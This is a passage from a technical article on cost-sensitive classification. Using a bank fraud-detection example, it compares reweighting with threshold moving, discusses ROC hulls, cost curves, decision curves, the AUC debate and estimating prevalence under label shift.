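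A flexible model might memorize an example that appears 990 times. Zadrozny and colleagues avoid duplicates by keeping each example with a probability proportional to its cost. If the largest fraud is €1,000, it always stays, while a €100 fraud stays 9% of the time and a legitimate payment 1% of the time. Each draw discards most of the data, so they draw several samples, train a classifier on each and combine the classifiers.

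### Two ways to get the cost ratio wrong

A bank that has reweighted its training set must leave the threshold at 0.5. If it also lowers the threshold to 4.8%, it applies the cost ratio twice. Training has already multiplied each payment's odds by 20, and the lower threshold flags payments whose multiplied odds are above 1 to 20. The bank therefore flags every payment with true odds above 1 to 400, as if a missed fraud cost 400 instead of 20. In the running example at a prevalence of 1%, it would flag 39% of payments instead of 4% and lose about 3,870, nearly twice what it would lose with no model. This could easily happen if one team trains the model and another sets the threshold.

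The other mistake is to use "balanced" class weights, a common option in machine learning software, without noticing what they imply. They give the two classes the same total weight, so each fraud counts (1 − π)/π times as much as a legitimate payment. This is the heuristic of taking the cost ratio from the class sizes, moved into training. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) points out that standard rebalancing assumes a relationship between costs and class sizes that does not hold in general. With the running example's actual cost ratio of 20, balanced weights have these results:

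| Prevalence | Cost ratio implied by balanced weights | Total cost with balanced weights | Total cost at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 4,600 | about 4,080 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,891 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 1,617 | about 182 |

The result is the halfway cut-off at every prevalence, which is too high at 10% and much too low at 0.1%.

### Getting the probabilities back

Weighted training distorts a model's probabilities by a known amount, so the bank can undo the distortion. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any number of classes. The bank divides each class's probability by that class's weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two classes, it can simply divide the odds of fraud by the ratio of the fraud weight to the non-fraud weight. If frauds had 20 times the weight and the model returns a probability of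 0.9, the odds are 9, and dividing by 20 gives odds of 0.45, or a probability of about 0.31. The bank can then apply whatever threshold its current costs require, without retraining.

Undersampling can also save computing time. A bank with billions of legitimate payments can train on a small random sample of them, then apply the same correction to the odds.

The correction works only if training shifted the odds by the full amount. The results of Andersen and colleagues make it possible to check this. They trained models on ten clinical datasets covering about 606,000 patients, with and without balancing the classes, and measured how far the predictions were from the observed frequencies. One of their measures, the calibration intercept, shows roughly how far the log-odds need to move (0 is ideal, and a negative number means that the model overestimates risk). If balancing shifts the odds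 as the theory says, the intercept should be minus the logarithm of the odds against the event:

| Data and model | Intercept predicted by the theory | After oversampling | After undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | −3.18 | −1.36 | −3.51 |
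| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

The theoretical shift is close to the observed one for undersampling in all four rows, but for oversampling only in the first two. In the other two, duplicating the positives shifted the predictions by less than half the theoretical amount, so the formula would overcorrect. Duplication also made the predictions too extreme, which a constant shift can't repair. Andersen and colleagues cite a simulation study by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage from balancing. A bank that corrects its odds by formula should therefore check the result on real payments, especially if it duplicated examples to train a flexible model.

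### Why Elkan advised against reweighting

Elkan proved the theorem but recommended against using it with the standard learning methods of the time, because changing the class frequencies has little useful effect on what those methods learn. The bank may as well train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterwards.

A Bayesian classifier models each class separately and then combines the two models using the prevalence. Reweighting changes only the prevalence, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. Neither method helps when the model's probabilities are wrong. Naive Bayes, the simplest classifier of this kind, assumes that features are independent within each class. If the data include both the country and the currency of a shop, naive Bayes counts nearly the same evidence twice. In the running example, counting all the evidence twice would square the likelihood ratio.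 The required ratio at a prevalence of 1% is 4.95, and naive Bayes would reach it when the true ratio is only 2.22. The bank would start flagging at a score of 1.40 instead of 1.80, which would raise the total cost from 1,197 to about 1,350.

Reweighting by 20 and using a threshold of 0.5 would flag the same payments, because the reweighting multiplies odds that are already wrong. But naive Bayes usually ranks cases well, so Elkan suggests trying different thresholds on real data and keeping the best. Here the best threshold would be about 20%, which puts the cut-off back at 1.80.

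Decision trees split the training set repeatedly, each time choosing the feature that best separates the classes. To compare features, the algorithm calculates the "impurity" of each group that a split would produce and averages it over the groups. If p is the share of frauds in a group, one possible measure of impurity is √(p(1 − p)). The average for a feature with values k is then

Σk P(k) √(P(fraud|k) P(legitimate|k)).

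By Bayes' rule, P(fraud|k) is π P(k|fraud)/P(k), and the same holds for legitimate payments with 1 − π. Putting these in cancels P(k) and leaves

√(π(1 − π)) × Σk √(P(k|fraud) P(k|legitimate)).

Prevalence appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every feature. Changing prevalence can't affect which feature has the lowest impurity, so reweighting doesn't affect how the tree grows. Elkan proves this in Theorem 3 for features with any number of values, extending a result by Drummond and Holte for two-valued features.

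Other measures of impurity do respond to prevalence. Suppose feature A appears in 80% of frauds and 20% of legitimate payments, and feature B in 40% of frauds and 1% of legitimate payments. A scores better on the square-root measure at any prevalence. On the Gini index, which uses p(1 − p), B scores better when 1% of payments are frauds and A scores better when the classes are balanced. Elkan expected the effect to be small in practice because all the usual measures have similar shapes.

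Pruning, which cuts back branches that don't seem to reduce errors, is highly sensitive to class frequencies. When frauds are rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes the whole tree to a single node that calls every payment legitimate. Reweighting could prevent this, but Elkan thought it better not to prune. The bank should instead smooth the probability at each leaf, for example by using (k + 1)/(n + 2) for a leaf with k frauds among n payments, so that small leaves don't get probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. But this formula gives a leaf with ten legitimate payments and no frauds a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, and if the threshold is lower than that, the bank would flag every payment in the leaf. Smoothing toward the overall prevalence avoids this problem.

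Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (2006), tested these options with C4.5 on twelve datasets. Using p* directly did slightly worse than weighting the training examples, with lower costs on five datasets and higher costs on seven. Searching for the best threshold by cross-validation, which tests each threshold on data held back from training, beat p* on nine datasets. When the cost ratio ranged from 2 to 20, the search also beat weighting on seven datasets and lost on three. This fits Elkan's advice, since raw probabilities from a tree are poor and a search can compensate for them. In another experiment, where costs followed class sizes, the search beat weighting on only six datasets and lost on five.

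### When the model can't fit the true probabilities

The best argument for weighting is that many models are too simple to represent the true probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) proves that if some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities, then, given enough data, ordinary training followed by a change of threshold is optimal for every cost ratio. If no setting does, the model's probabilities must be wrong for some inputs, and the costs determine where those errors do the least harm.

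They illustrate this with two classes that form oval clouds of points in a plane, one stretched horizontally and the other vertically. The ideal boundary is a curve, but the model is limited to straight lines. The best line turns as the cost ratio changes, and the best lines for the two extreme ratios are at right angles. Weighted training can turn the line, while moving the threshold only shifts it without turning it.

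Finding a better direction for the line takes a lot of data. With 10 training examples, the cost-sensitive methods couldn't do it reliably. With large samples they could, but moving the threshold was then nearly as good, because the extra errors it made were mostly low-cost ones. The results on real data were similar. The methods' costs hardly differed on two datasets with a few hundred examples each, but on two with about 19,000 and 33,000, a method that minimizes an approximation of the actual cost did noticeably better than moving the threshold. Weighting generally came close to that method and is easier to compute, so Dmochowski and colleagues recommend it.

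Their most striking result comes from 1,000 loan applicants at a German bank. Moving the threshold earned an average of 3 Deutsche Marks per applicant, and weighting earned 19.8. The difference was statistically significant in a sign test, but that test counts how many applicants each method did better on and ignores the amounts. The standard errors of the two averages were 18.1 and 14.7, so the evidence that weighting earned more money is weak.

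Later theory supports the distinction. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that, with enough data, fitting the probabilities first is better if the model can represent the truth. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, show that fitting first can still be better when the model is only slightly wrong. Building the costs into the fit is better once the model is wrong enough. Their analysis covers decisions that vary continuously, such as how much stock to order, so it applies to flagging payments only by analogy.

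A bank could also respond to a poor fit by using a more flexible model. Dmochowski and colleagues object that flexible models need more data, and that if frauds are rare and costly, the effective sample size is closer to the number of frauds than to the number of payments. The same shortage affects weighting, since weighting makes the result depend heavily on those few frauds.

### Weights that fade during training

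Deep neural networks are so flexible that they can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves no errors for the weights to trade off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship between the weight ratio and the share of images a network classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, about the same as for networks that differed only in their random starting values (78%).

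An earlier result for linear models suggests why. When a straight line can separate the classes, continued training moves the boundary toward the line with the widest margin. That line depends only on where the nearest points are, so counting a point 256 times doesn't move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of the effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) finds it again on the same images. For a related reason, the weight that minimizes the error rate of the worse-off class shrinks as the classes move further apart, according to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025).

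Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept part of their influence in some settings, such as when they used L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters. But then the influence of a 20:1 weight depends on the strength of the penalty, which the bank's costs don't determine. Someone who trains a deep network with a weight of 20 therefore can't assume that its effective threshold is 1/21, and can't safely divide the odds by 20 afterwards either.

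### Tests of training with weights

If weighting helped a model learn, the model should rank cases better. Andersen and colleagues found that balancing the classes had almost no effect on ranking. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The only gain they highlight came from undersampling 3.7 million blood glucose readings, where AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. They tested only a 1:1 ratio, so milder rebalancing might do less damage, but they found no general benefit that changing the threshold couldn't provide.

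Autor and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained networks on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, and made one class 99 times as important as each of the others. In one version they put the weight into training. In the other they trained without weights, then multiplied the chosen class's probability by 99 and rescaled. They judged both versions by the weighted loss, a measure of how good the probabilities are when the chosen class counts 99 times as much, and by a weighted score for correct decisions. The figures are averages of five runs:

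| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, weighted afterwards | Decision score, weighted in training | Decision score, weighted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
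| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Weighting after training gave a lower loss than weighted training in every row, even though weighted training used exactly that loss. Except for infiltration, the worst run with weighting afterwards beat the best run of weighted training. The decisions improved much less, and for cardiomegaly and infiltration the average scores were the same to three decimal places.

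The pneumonia result depends on few patients. About 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, and at that rate the test set would have contained only about 55 cases. Repeating the training five times shows how much the result varies between runs, but not how much it would vary with different patients. Also, all these networks chose among several classes. An earlier study by three of the same researchers had networks distinguish only pneumonia from everything else and found a much smaller effect, so a bank with two classes might gain little from either method.

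### Does weighting weaken the incentive to learn?

Autor and colleagues explain their results in economic terms. Training changes a model in whatever direction reduces its loss, so the loss acts as an incentive. It affects both how the model turns what it has learned into an output and how much there is to gain from learning more. Weighting the loss gets that conversion right but can weaken the incentive to learn more.

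Suppose a model gives a group of X-rays a 30% chance of showing pneumonia, and more detailed features would split the group into halves with chances of 10% and 50%. In ordinary training, learning those features reduces the average loss on the group by 0.102. If pneumonia cases are weighted 99 times as heavily as the others, with the two weights scaled to average 1, the reduction is only 0.008. The best outputs under the weighted loss are 97.7% for the undivided group, and 91.7% and 99% for the two halves. These are all close to certainty, so telling the halves apart lowers the loss only slightly.

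The effect disappears at low probabilities. Splitting a group with a 1% chance into halves with 0.2% and 1.8% reduces the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the ordinary loss by 0.0037. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive when probabilities are extreme. Pneumonia was so rare in their data that most of the X-rays probably fell in this low range, so it's not clear that weaker incentives explain the gap there.

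Noise is another possible explanation. The training set would have contained about 190 images of pneumonia, and with a weight of 99 they would make up nearly a quarter of the total weight. Chance features of those few images could then strongly influence the model, as Dmochowski and colleagues warned. Autor and colleagues consider the similar explanation that unweighted estimates are generally more precise. They object that unweighted training should then do better even without the later correction, and it doesn't. This objection is unconvincing because, without the correction, the probabilities are wrong for the weighted loss however precise they are, so a poor result is little evidence against noise.

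Kang and Mussmann ran a more recent test with costs that varied between examples. Mistakes were more costly on clear cases, such as comments that nearly all annotators called toxic, than on borderline ones. They measured the share of the total possible cost that each model incurred. Weighting reduced this share from 4.2% to 3.6% on photographs of injured turkeys, raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% on photographs of plants, and made little difference on toxic comments and blood pressure. Zadrozny's sampling method and Elkan's threshold gave no consistent gain either. But these costs are a weak test of Theorem 1 because they depend mainly on how clear a case is. The lowest-cost action is then usually to predict the most probable label, so no method has much to gain. A fixed cost ratio of 20:1 between the classes changes many more decisions.

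Weighting did reduce the cost by 20% on artificial data whose costs were almost entirely predictable from the features. Kang and Mussmann suggest that this predictability determines whether weighting helps. On the plant photographs, weighting was harmful when they trained only the last layer of a network, but it helped when they retrained the whole network, which may have learned features that predict the costs. Improving the model usually had a larger effect than weighting. On toxic comments, retraining the whole network instead of the last layer cut the cost from 3.3% to 1.8% without any weights.

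## Choosing a cut-off when costs or prevalence are uncertain

A bank rarely knows its prevalence or cost ratio exactly. It may know only that between 0.5% and 2% of payments are fraudulent and that a missed fraud costs 10 to 30 times as much as a false alarm. The bank can still use these ranges to rule out most cut-offs, because prevalence and costs affect the choice through a single number.

### Lines of equal cost

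The average cost per payment is

π c_FN × (1 − true-positive rate) + (1 − π) c_FP × false-positive rate.

Two points on an ROC plot have the same cost if the extra frauds caught at one of them exactly pay for its extra false alarms. Points of equal cost therefore lie on a straight line with slope

(1 − π)c_FP / (π c_FN).

Lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs, so the best cut-off is where the ROC curve touches the highest line of this slope. The slope is also the likelihood ratio the bank requires before it flags a payment. The slope of an ROC curve at any cut-off equals the likelihood ratio at that score, so the plot and the earlier formula give the same cut-off.

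In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett work through two scenarios with five negatives for every positive. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5. If a missed positive costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 5/25, or 1/5. With the running example's model, a slope of 5 puts the cut-off at 1.80, which catches 58% of positives and flags 3.6% of negatives. A slope of 1/5 puts it at 0.20, which catches 96% and flags 42%. At a prevalence of 1%, the bank's slope is 4.95, almost the same as in the first scenario, so its best cut-off is also 1.80.

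Uncertain costs give a range of slopes. Provost and Fawcett keep the ratio of five negatives to one positive and suppose that a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a missed positive $200 to $250. The slope is then between 1/5 and 1/2. In their illustration, the same classifier is best throughout this range, and only its threshold needs fine tuning. If the slope could instead be anywhere from 1/2 to 3, three classifiers would each be best for part of the range, so finding out more about the costs would be worthwhile.

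For the bank with 0.5% to 2% fraud and a cost ratio of 10 to 30, the slope is between 1.6 and 19.9, and the best cut-off is between 1.25 and 2.50. A cut-off of 1 would cost the bank more than a cut-off of 1.25 in every case it considers possible.

### The convex hull

Suppose the bank can choose between three fraud rules. Rule A flags 10% of legitimate payments and catches 60% of frauds, rule B flags 20% and catches 65%, and rule C flags 30% and catches 90%. Rule B is never the best choice, although it may look like a reasonable compromise.

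We can see why by tossing a coin for each payment to decide whether to apply A or C. This flags 20% of legitimate payments, as B does, but catches 75% of frauds, so it costs less than B whatever the prevalence and the costs. Its cost is the average of the costs of A and C, so at least one of those two rules costs no more than the coin toss, and therefore less than B.

The convex hull is the boundary formed by stretching a string over the top of all the points on the ROC plot, from "flag nobody" at the bottom left to "flag everybody" at the top right. B lies below the hull, between A and C. Provost and Fawcett prove that for any prevalence and costs, one of the corners of the hull has the lowest cost. The bank can therefore discard every model that never reaches the hull and choose among the rest when it knows more about its costs and prevalence. It can also ignore any new model that doesn't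 extend the hull.

In the running example the ROC curve bulges outward everywhere, so every cut-off is on the hull. If fraud scores instead have a standard deviation of 2, cut-offs below about 0.08 lie under the hull, and a bank limited to a single cut-off should never use them. Once prevalence passes about 14%, the bank should switch directly from a cut-off of 0.08 to flagging everybody.

### Cost curves and the operating range

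Slopes are hard to judge by eye. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, put the operating conditions on the horizontal axis instead:

x = π c_FN / (π c_FN + (1 − π)c_FP).

The denominator is the cost of getting every decision wrong, and x is the part of it that comes from missed positives. The vertical axis shows the actual cost as a fraction of the same maximum, which works out as

false-negative rate × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x).

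Each cut-off is therefore a straight line from its false-positive rate on the left to its false-negative rate on the right. At a cut-off of 0.60, the line falls from 0.27 to 0.08. Flagging nobody gives a line that rises from 0 to 1, and flagging everybody gives one that falls from 1 to 0. The lowest line at each x gives the best achievable cost, and these lowest segments together form the "lower envelope". Each segment corresponds to a corner of the convex hull.

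The operating range of a cut-off is the set of conditions in which it costs less than both flagging nobody and flagging everybody. A cut-off of 0.60 beats flagging nobody if the frauds it catches are worth more than its false alarms cost:

20π × 0.919 > (1 − π) × 0.274.

This holds when prevalence is above about 1.5%. The cut-off beats flagging everybody if the frauds it misses cost less than the false alarms it avoids:

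20π × 0.081 < (1 − π) × 0.726.

This holds below about 31%. The same calculation for other cut-offs gives:

| Cut-off | Beats flagging nobody above | Beats flagging everybody below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5% | 31% |
| 1.00 | 0.93% | 21% |
| 1.80 | 0.31% | 10% |
| 2.96 | 0.05% | 5.7% |

If the cost ratio were 10 instead of 20, the prevalence range for the 0.60 cut-off would be 2.9% to 47%. On Drummond and Holte's axis, the range is 0.23 to 0.90 for both cost ratios, because x already includes the costs.

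The envelope also shows the prevalence at which to switch cut-offs. A bank whose software offers only 0.60, 1.80 and 2.96 should use 2.96 when prevalence is below 0.42%, 1.80 from 0.42% to 3.4%, and 0.60 above that. At 3.4%, cut-offs of 0.60 and 1.80 each cost about a quarter more than the ideal cut-off of 1.18, so a fourth setting near 1.18 would be useful.

Researchers can easily miss a classifier's operating range if they don't plot it. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier experiment that trained decision trees on sonar data and tested them at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. At ratios of 5 and 10, putting every case in the same class would have cost less than using any of the trees. In another example, on Japanese credit data, a rule that uses a single feature beats a full decision tree whenever x is above 0.445.

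### One cut-off for a whole range

Now suppose the bank has to fix one cut-off for a year, with a cost ratio of 20 and a prevalence anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The cut-off it should choose depends on what it is willing to assume.

A minimax rule picks the cut-off whose worst possible cost is lowest. If any prevalence is possible, the bank needs a cut-off that costs the same at every prevalence, so 20 times the false-negative rate must equal the false-positive rate. This happens at a score of 0.03, where a batch of 10,000 payments costs about 4,880 whatever the prevalence. That is the best cut-off for a prevalence of 26%, the worst case for this model but far above anything the bank expects. If the rule considers only the bank's range, it amounts to assuming the highest prevalence in that range, 10%, for which the best cut-off is 0.60.

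The choice of cut-off also depends on how the bank measures cost. On Drummond and Holte's normalized scale, a cut-off's cost line is flat when its two error rates are equal, so the minimax choice over all conditions is the halfway cut-off of 1.

A milder version minimizes the largest regret, where regret is the extra cost over that of the best cut-off for the true prevalence. Under this rule, the bank's cut-off is 1.17, with a regret of about 1,070 at both ends of the range.

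The Neyman–Pearson rule doesn't use costs or prevalence. The bank caps one error rate and minimises the other. If it flags at most 5% of legitimate payments, the cut-off is 1.64 and the model catches 64% of frauds. This is a natural choice if a regulator or a contract sets the cap. Otherwise, like a fixed true-positive rate, a 5% cap has the drawback that the cost ratio it implies changes with prevalence, from 27 at 1% fraud to 2.5 at 10%. Provost and Fawcett point out that meeting a cap exactly may require choosing between two classifiers at random. With a cap of 20%, the coin toss between rules A and C is better than any of the three rules alone. But the bank could then treat two customers with identical payments differently, which would be hard to explain to them.

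The bank could also average the cost over its range of prevalences. If it treats prevalence as uniform on the log-odds scale, so that 0.1% to 1% gets about as much weight as 1% to 10%, the average prevalence is 2.2%. For a fixed cut-off, cost is a linear function of prevalence, so the best cut-off depends only on this average and is 1.40. Weighting every prevalence in the range equally would raise the average to 5% and lower the cut-off to 0.97, so the bank needs to justify its weights as well as the limits of the range.

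| Rule | Cut-off | Cost at 0.1% fraud | Cost at 1% | Cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, any prevalence | 0.03 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 4,880 |
| Minimax, 0.1% to 10% | 0.60 | 2,750 | 2,870 | 4,080 |
| Smallest largest regret | 1.17 | 1,250 | 1,600 | 5,150 |
| Average over log odds | 1.40 | 870 | 1,350 | 6,190 |
| False-positive rate of 5% | 1.64 | 570 | 1,220 | 7,680 |
| Flag nobody | None | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
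| Best for each prevalence | 2.96, 1.80, 0.60 | 180 | 1,200 | 4,080 |

Averaging seems the most sensible default for a bank that processes many batches and can absorb a bad one, but minimax makes more sense if a single bad batch could ruin the bank. No fixed cut-off does well at both ends of a hundredfold range, so better information about prevalence would help more than a more sophisticated rule.

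### Comparing models over a range

Often the bank can change the cut-off later but has to choose a model now. Decision curves, which researchers introduced in medicine in 2006, compare models over a range of probability thresholds. For each threshold p*, the model flags everyone whose predicted probability is at least p*, and its net benefit is

true positives/n − false positives/n × p*/(1 − p*),

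where n is the number of cases. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. With calibrated probabilities and 1% fraud, the running example gives these net benefits per 10,000 payments:

| p* | Cost ratio | Model | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 68 | 0 |
| 4.8% | 20 | 40 | −395 |
| 16.7% | 5 | 19 | −1,880 |

A net benefit of 40 is worth as much as catching 40 frauds with no false alarms. Multiplying it by the cost of a missed fraud gives a saving of about 800, which is the difference between the cost of flagging nobody (2,000) and the cost at the best cut-off (1,197).

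A decision curve covers a range of thresholds because people disagree about costs. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the ratio of harms is usually subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. But the curve takes prevalence from the data, so it doesn't cover uncertainty about that. It penalizes miscalibration because it compares p* with the probabilities the model gives. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One had the higher AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. AUC and a calibration plot don't show how much the better ranking is worth, whereas net benefit measures the effects of ranking and calibration in the same units.

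If one model's curve is higher throughout the plausible range, the bank can simply choose it. If the curves cross within the range, the bank has to give the thresholds weights. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, proposed the H-measure for this. It averages the lowest achievable cost over a distribution of p*, then compares the result with a model that can't separate the classes at all:

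H = 1 − (average cost with the model) / (average cost without it).

When the costs are known, H needs no averaging over cost ratios. For the bank at 1% fraud, H would be 1 − 1,197/2,000, or 0.40. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* describes H as extending a measure for a known cost ratio to cases where the ratio is uncertain.

Hand's default distribution was symmetric around p* = 0.5, where the two errors cost the same. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced it with one that peaks where p* equals the prevalence. In *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance* (2021), Hand and Anagnostopoulos justify this by arguing that mistakes on a rare class usually cost more. But the new default is very broad. At 1% fraud, it puts about 81% of its weight on cases where a missed fraud costs less than 9 times as much as a false alarm, and a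 quarter of its weight on cases where the false alarm costs more. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers choose their own distribution where possible, and a bank should do so. It should do the same for prevalence, because their default for an unknown prevalence is centered on 50% and puts less than 3% of its weight below 10%.

Flores and colleagues argue that few doctors have any intuition for the spread of such distributions. They ask instead for a lower and an upper limit on prevalence, fix the cost ratio, and average the net benefit uniformly over the log odds of prevalence between those limits. The model's probabilities are corrected for each prevalence, so the average measures performance when the prevalence will be known at the time of use. The calculation is a version of the ordinary log score, which penalizes a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave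 to the true outcome. They "clip" the probabilities at limits set by the prevalence range and the cost ratio, so that only errors that could change a decision within the range count. If the cost ratio is uncertain too, their simple formula no longer applies and the mathematics becomes much harder to interpret.

### The thresholds behind a metric

A summary metric also contains an assumption about how people will set the threshold. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show this with two models. Model A has the higher AUC (0.79 against 0.67). Model B has the better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0.24 against 0.33, where lower is better). They calculated the expected loss of each model with three ways of setting the threshold, treating all values of p* as equally likely:

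| How the user sets the threshold | Loss of A | Loss of B | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| At p*, trusting the probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| By rank, flagging a share set by the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUC |

Model A is better for someone who relies only on its ranking, and model B is better for someone who uses its probabilities as given. Neither metric alone is enough to choose between them.

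Two integrals give the link with the Brier score. Let a false positive cost 2p* and a false negative cost 2(1 − p*), so that p* is the right threshold, and average over p* uniformly from 0 to 1. A legitimate payment with predicted probability q is flagged whenever p* is below q, so its average cost is the integral of 2p* from 0 to q, which is q². A fraudulent payment with the same q is missed whenever p* is above q, so its average cost is the integral of 2(1 − p*) from q to 1, which is (1 − q)². These are the squared errors that the Brier score averages. The score has a weakness for fraud detection, because half of the weight falls on cases where a false alarm costs more than a miss.

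The rank method, in the version that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues link to AUC, flags a share of cases equal to c_FN/(c_FN + c_FP). With a cost ratio of 20, the bank would flag 95% of payments whatever the prevalence. If 1% of payments were fraudulent, this would cost about 9,400, nearly five times as much as flagging none.

If the user can always find the best cut-off, the matching metric is the area under the cost curve. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic, because a cut-off that is best on the validation data may not be best on new data. They recommend the Brier score when the probabilities are reliable. When only the ranking is reliable, they recommend the area under the cost curve if there is enough data to estimate the convex hull well, and AUC if there isn't.

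### The argument over AUC

Hand objects to AUC because it weights costs differently for different models, even though the cost of missing a fraud doesn't depend on which model a bank uses. If the user always chooses the best threshold, AUC is equivalent to an average loss in which the weights on p* come from the model's own distribution of probabilities. AUC therefore evaluates a model that gives most payments a fraud probability near 1% mainly at cost ratios near 99, and one that gives most of them 20% mainly at ratios near 4.

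Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming optimal thresholds. If the user instead uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the cut-off, the expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises, with the same distribution of costs for every model. On a scale where the worst possible loss is 1, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the random cut-offs are bad.

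Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the mathematics but find the user's behavior odd, because someone who can't adjust the threshold to the costs would do better to pick the one that suits the average cost than to pick at random. They add that treating every rank as an equally likely cut-off is a strong assumption, since nobody screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would want to flag 90% of the population. This objection seems right for rare positives, and it also applies to the later rank method. Both sides agree that AUC is a consistent measure of how well a model separates the classes. They disagree only about whether it also measures the quality of decisions.

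AUC also ignores calibration, as in the ADNEX example. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with predictions of death in hospital from APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care patients. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients because the model separated those who died from those who survived more sharply. But its probabilities for African American patients were badly miscalibrated, while those for Caucasian patients had almost no calibration error. The AUC would have misled a hospital that used the same probability threshold for everyone.

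The hospital can recalibrate the probabilities, which needn't change the AUC, but this works only if there is enough data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite evidence that isotonic regression, a flexible recalibration method closely related to the convex hull, overfits when data are scarce. In the public data that Flores and colleagues used, about 10% of patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died, so deaths of African American patients would make up only around 1% of the records. Flores and colleagues say the sample is too small to generalize from.

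## Estimating a new prevalence from unlabelled cases

Elkan's correction requires the new prevalence, which a bank often learns late because a customer may take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. But the bank has every payment's score immediately. If only the prevalence has changed, the bank can estimate it from the scores alone. Researchers call this task quantification.

The obvious estimate of prevalence is the share of payments that the model flags. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls this "classify and count" and notes that it is biased under some kinds of shift. In the running example, with a cut-off of 0.60 and a true prevalence of 1%, the bank flags 2,805 of 10,000 payments, so this method would estimate the prevalence of fraud at 28%.

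Counting positive predictions can also underestimate the prevalence. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained to recognize pneumonia when 0.1% of patients had it. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients, and they suspect that the true share is even higher. If the model detects half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of patients without pneumonia, the true share is 9.9%.

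### Inverting the error rates

Under label shift, the false-positive rate (FPR) and true-positive rate (TPR) at a given cut-off stay the same. The flagged share is an average of the two, weighted by prevalence:

flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the bank, this is (28.05% − 27.4%) / (91.9% − 27.4%), or 1%. Lipton and colleagues found an antecedent of the formula in a 1966 epidemiology paper on screening tests, and *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) derives it again to estimate how many files are malicious.

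With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class, and the error rates form a table called a confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues solve these equations for any classifier, however inaccurate or badly calibrated, provided that the matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that TPR and FPR differ. On images of handwritten digits, their estimates improved faster with more data than those of a rival method, which could not run on more than about 8,000 examples.

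Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any error in the flagged share. Even if the bank knows both rates exactly, its estimate from 10,000 payments has a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of 0.7 percentage points. At a prevalence of 1%, about one such batch in 13 would give a negative estimate. With a cut-off of 2.5, the model catches only 31% of frauds, but far fewer false alarms add noise to the estimate, so the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points. The bank may therefore want one cut-off for estimating prevalence and another for stopping payments.

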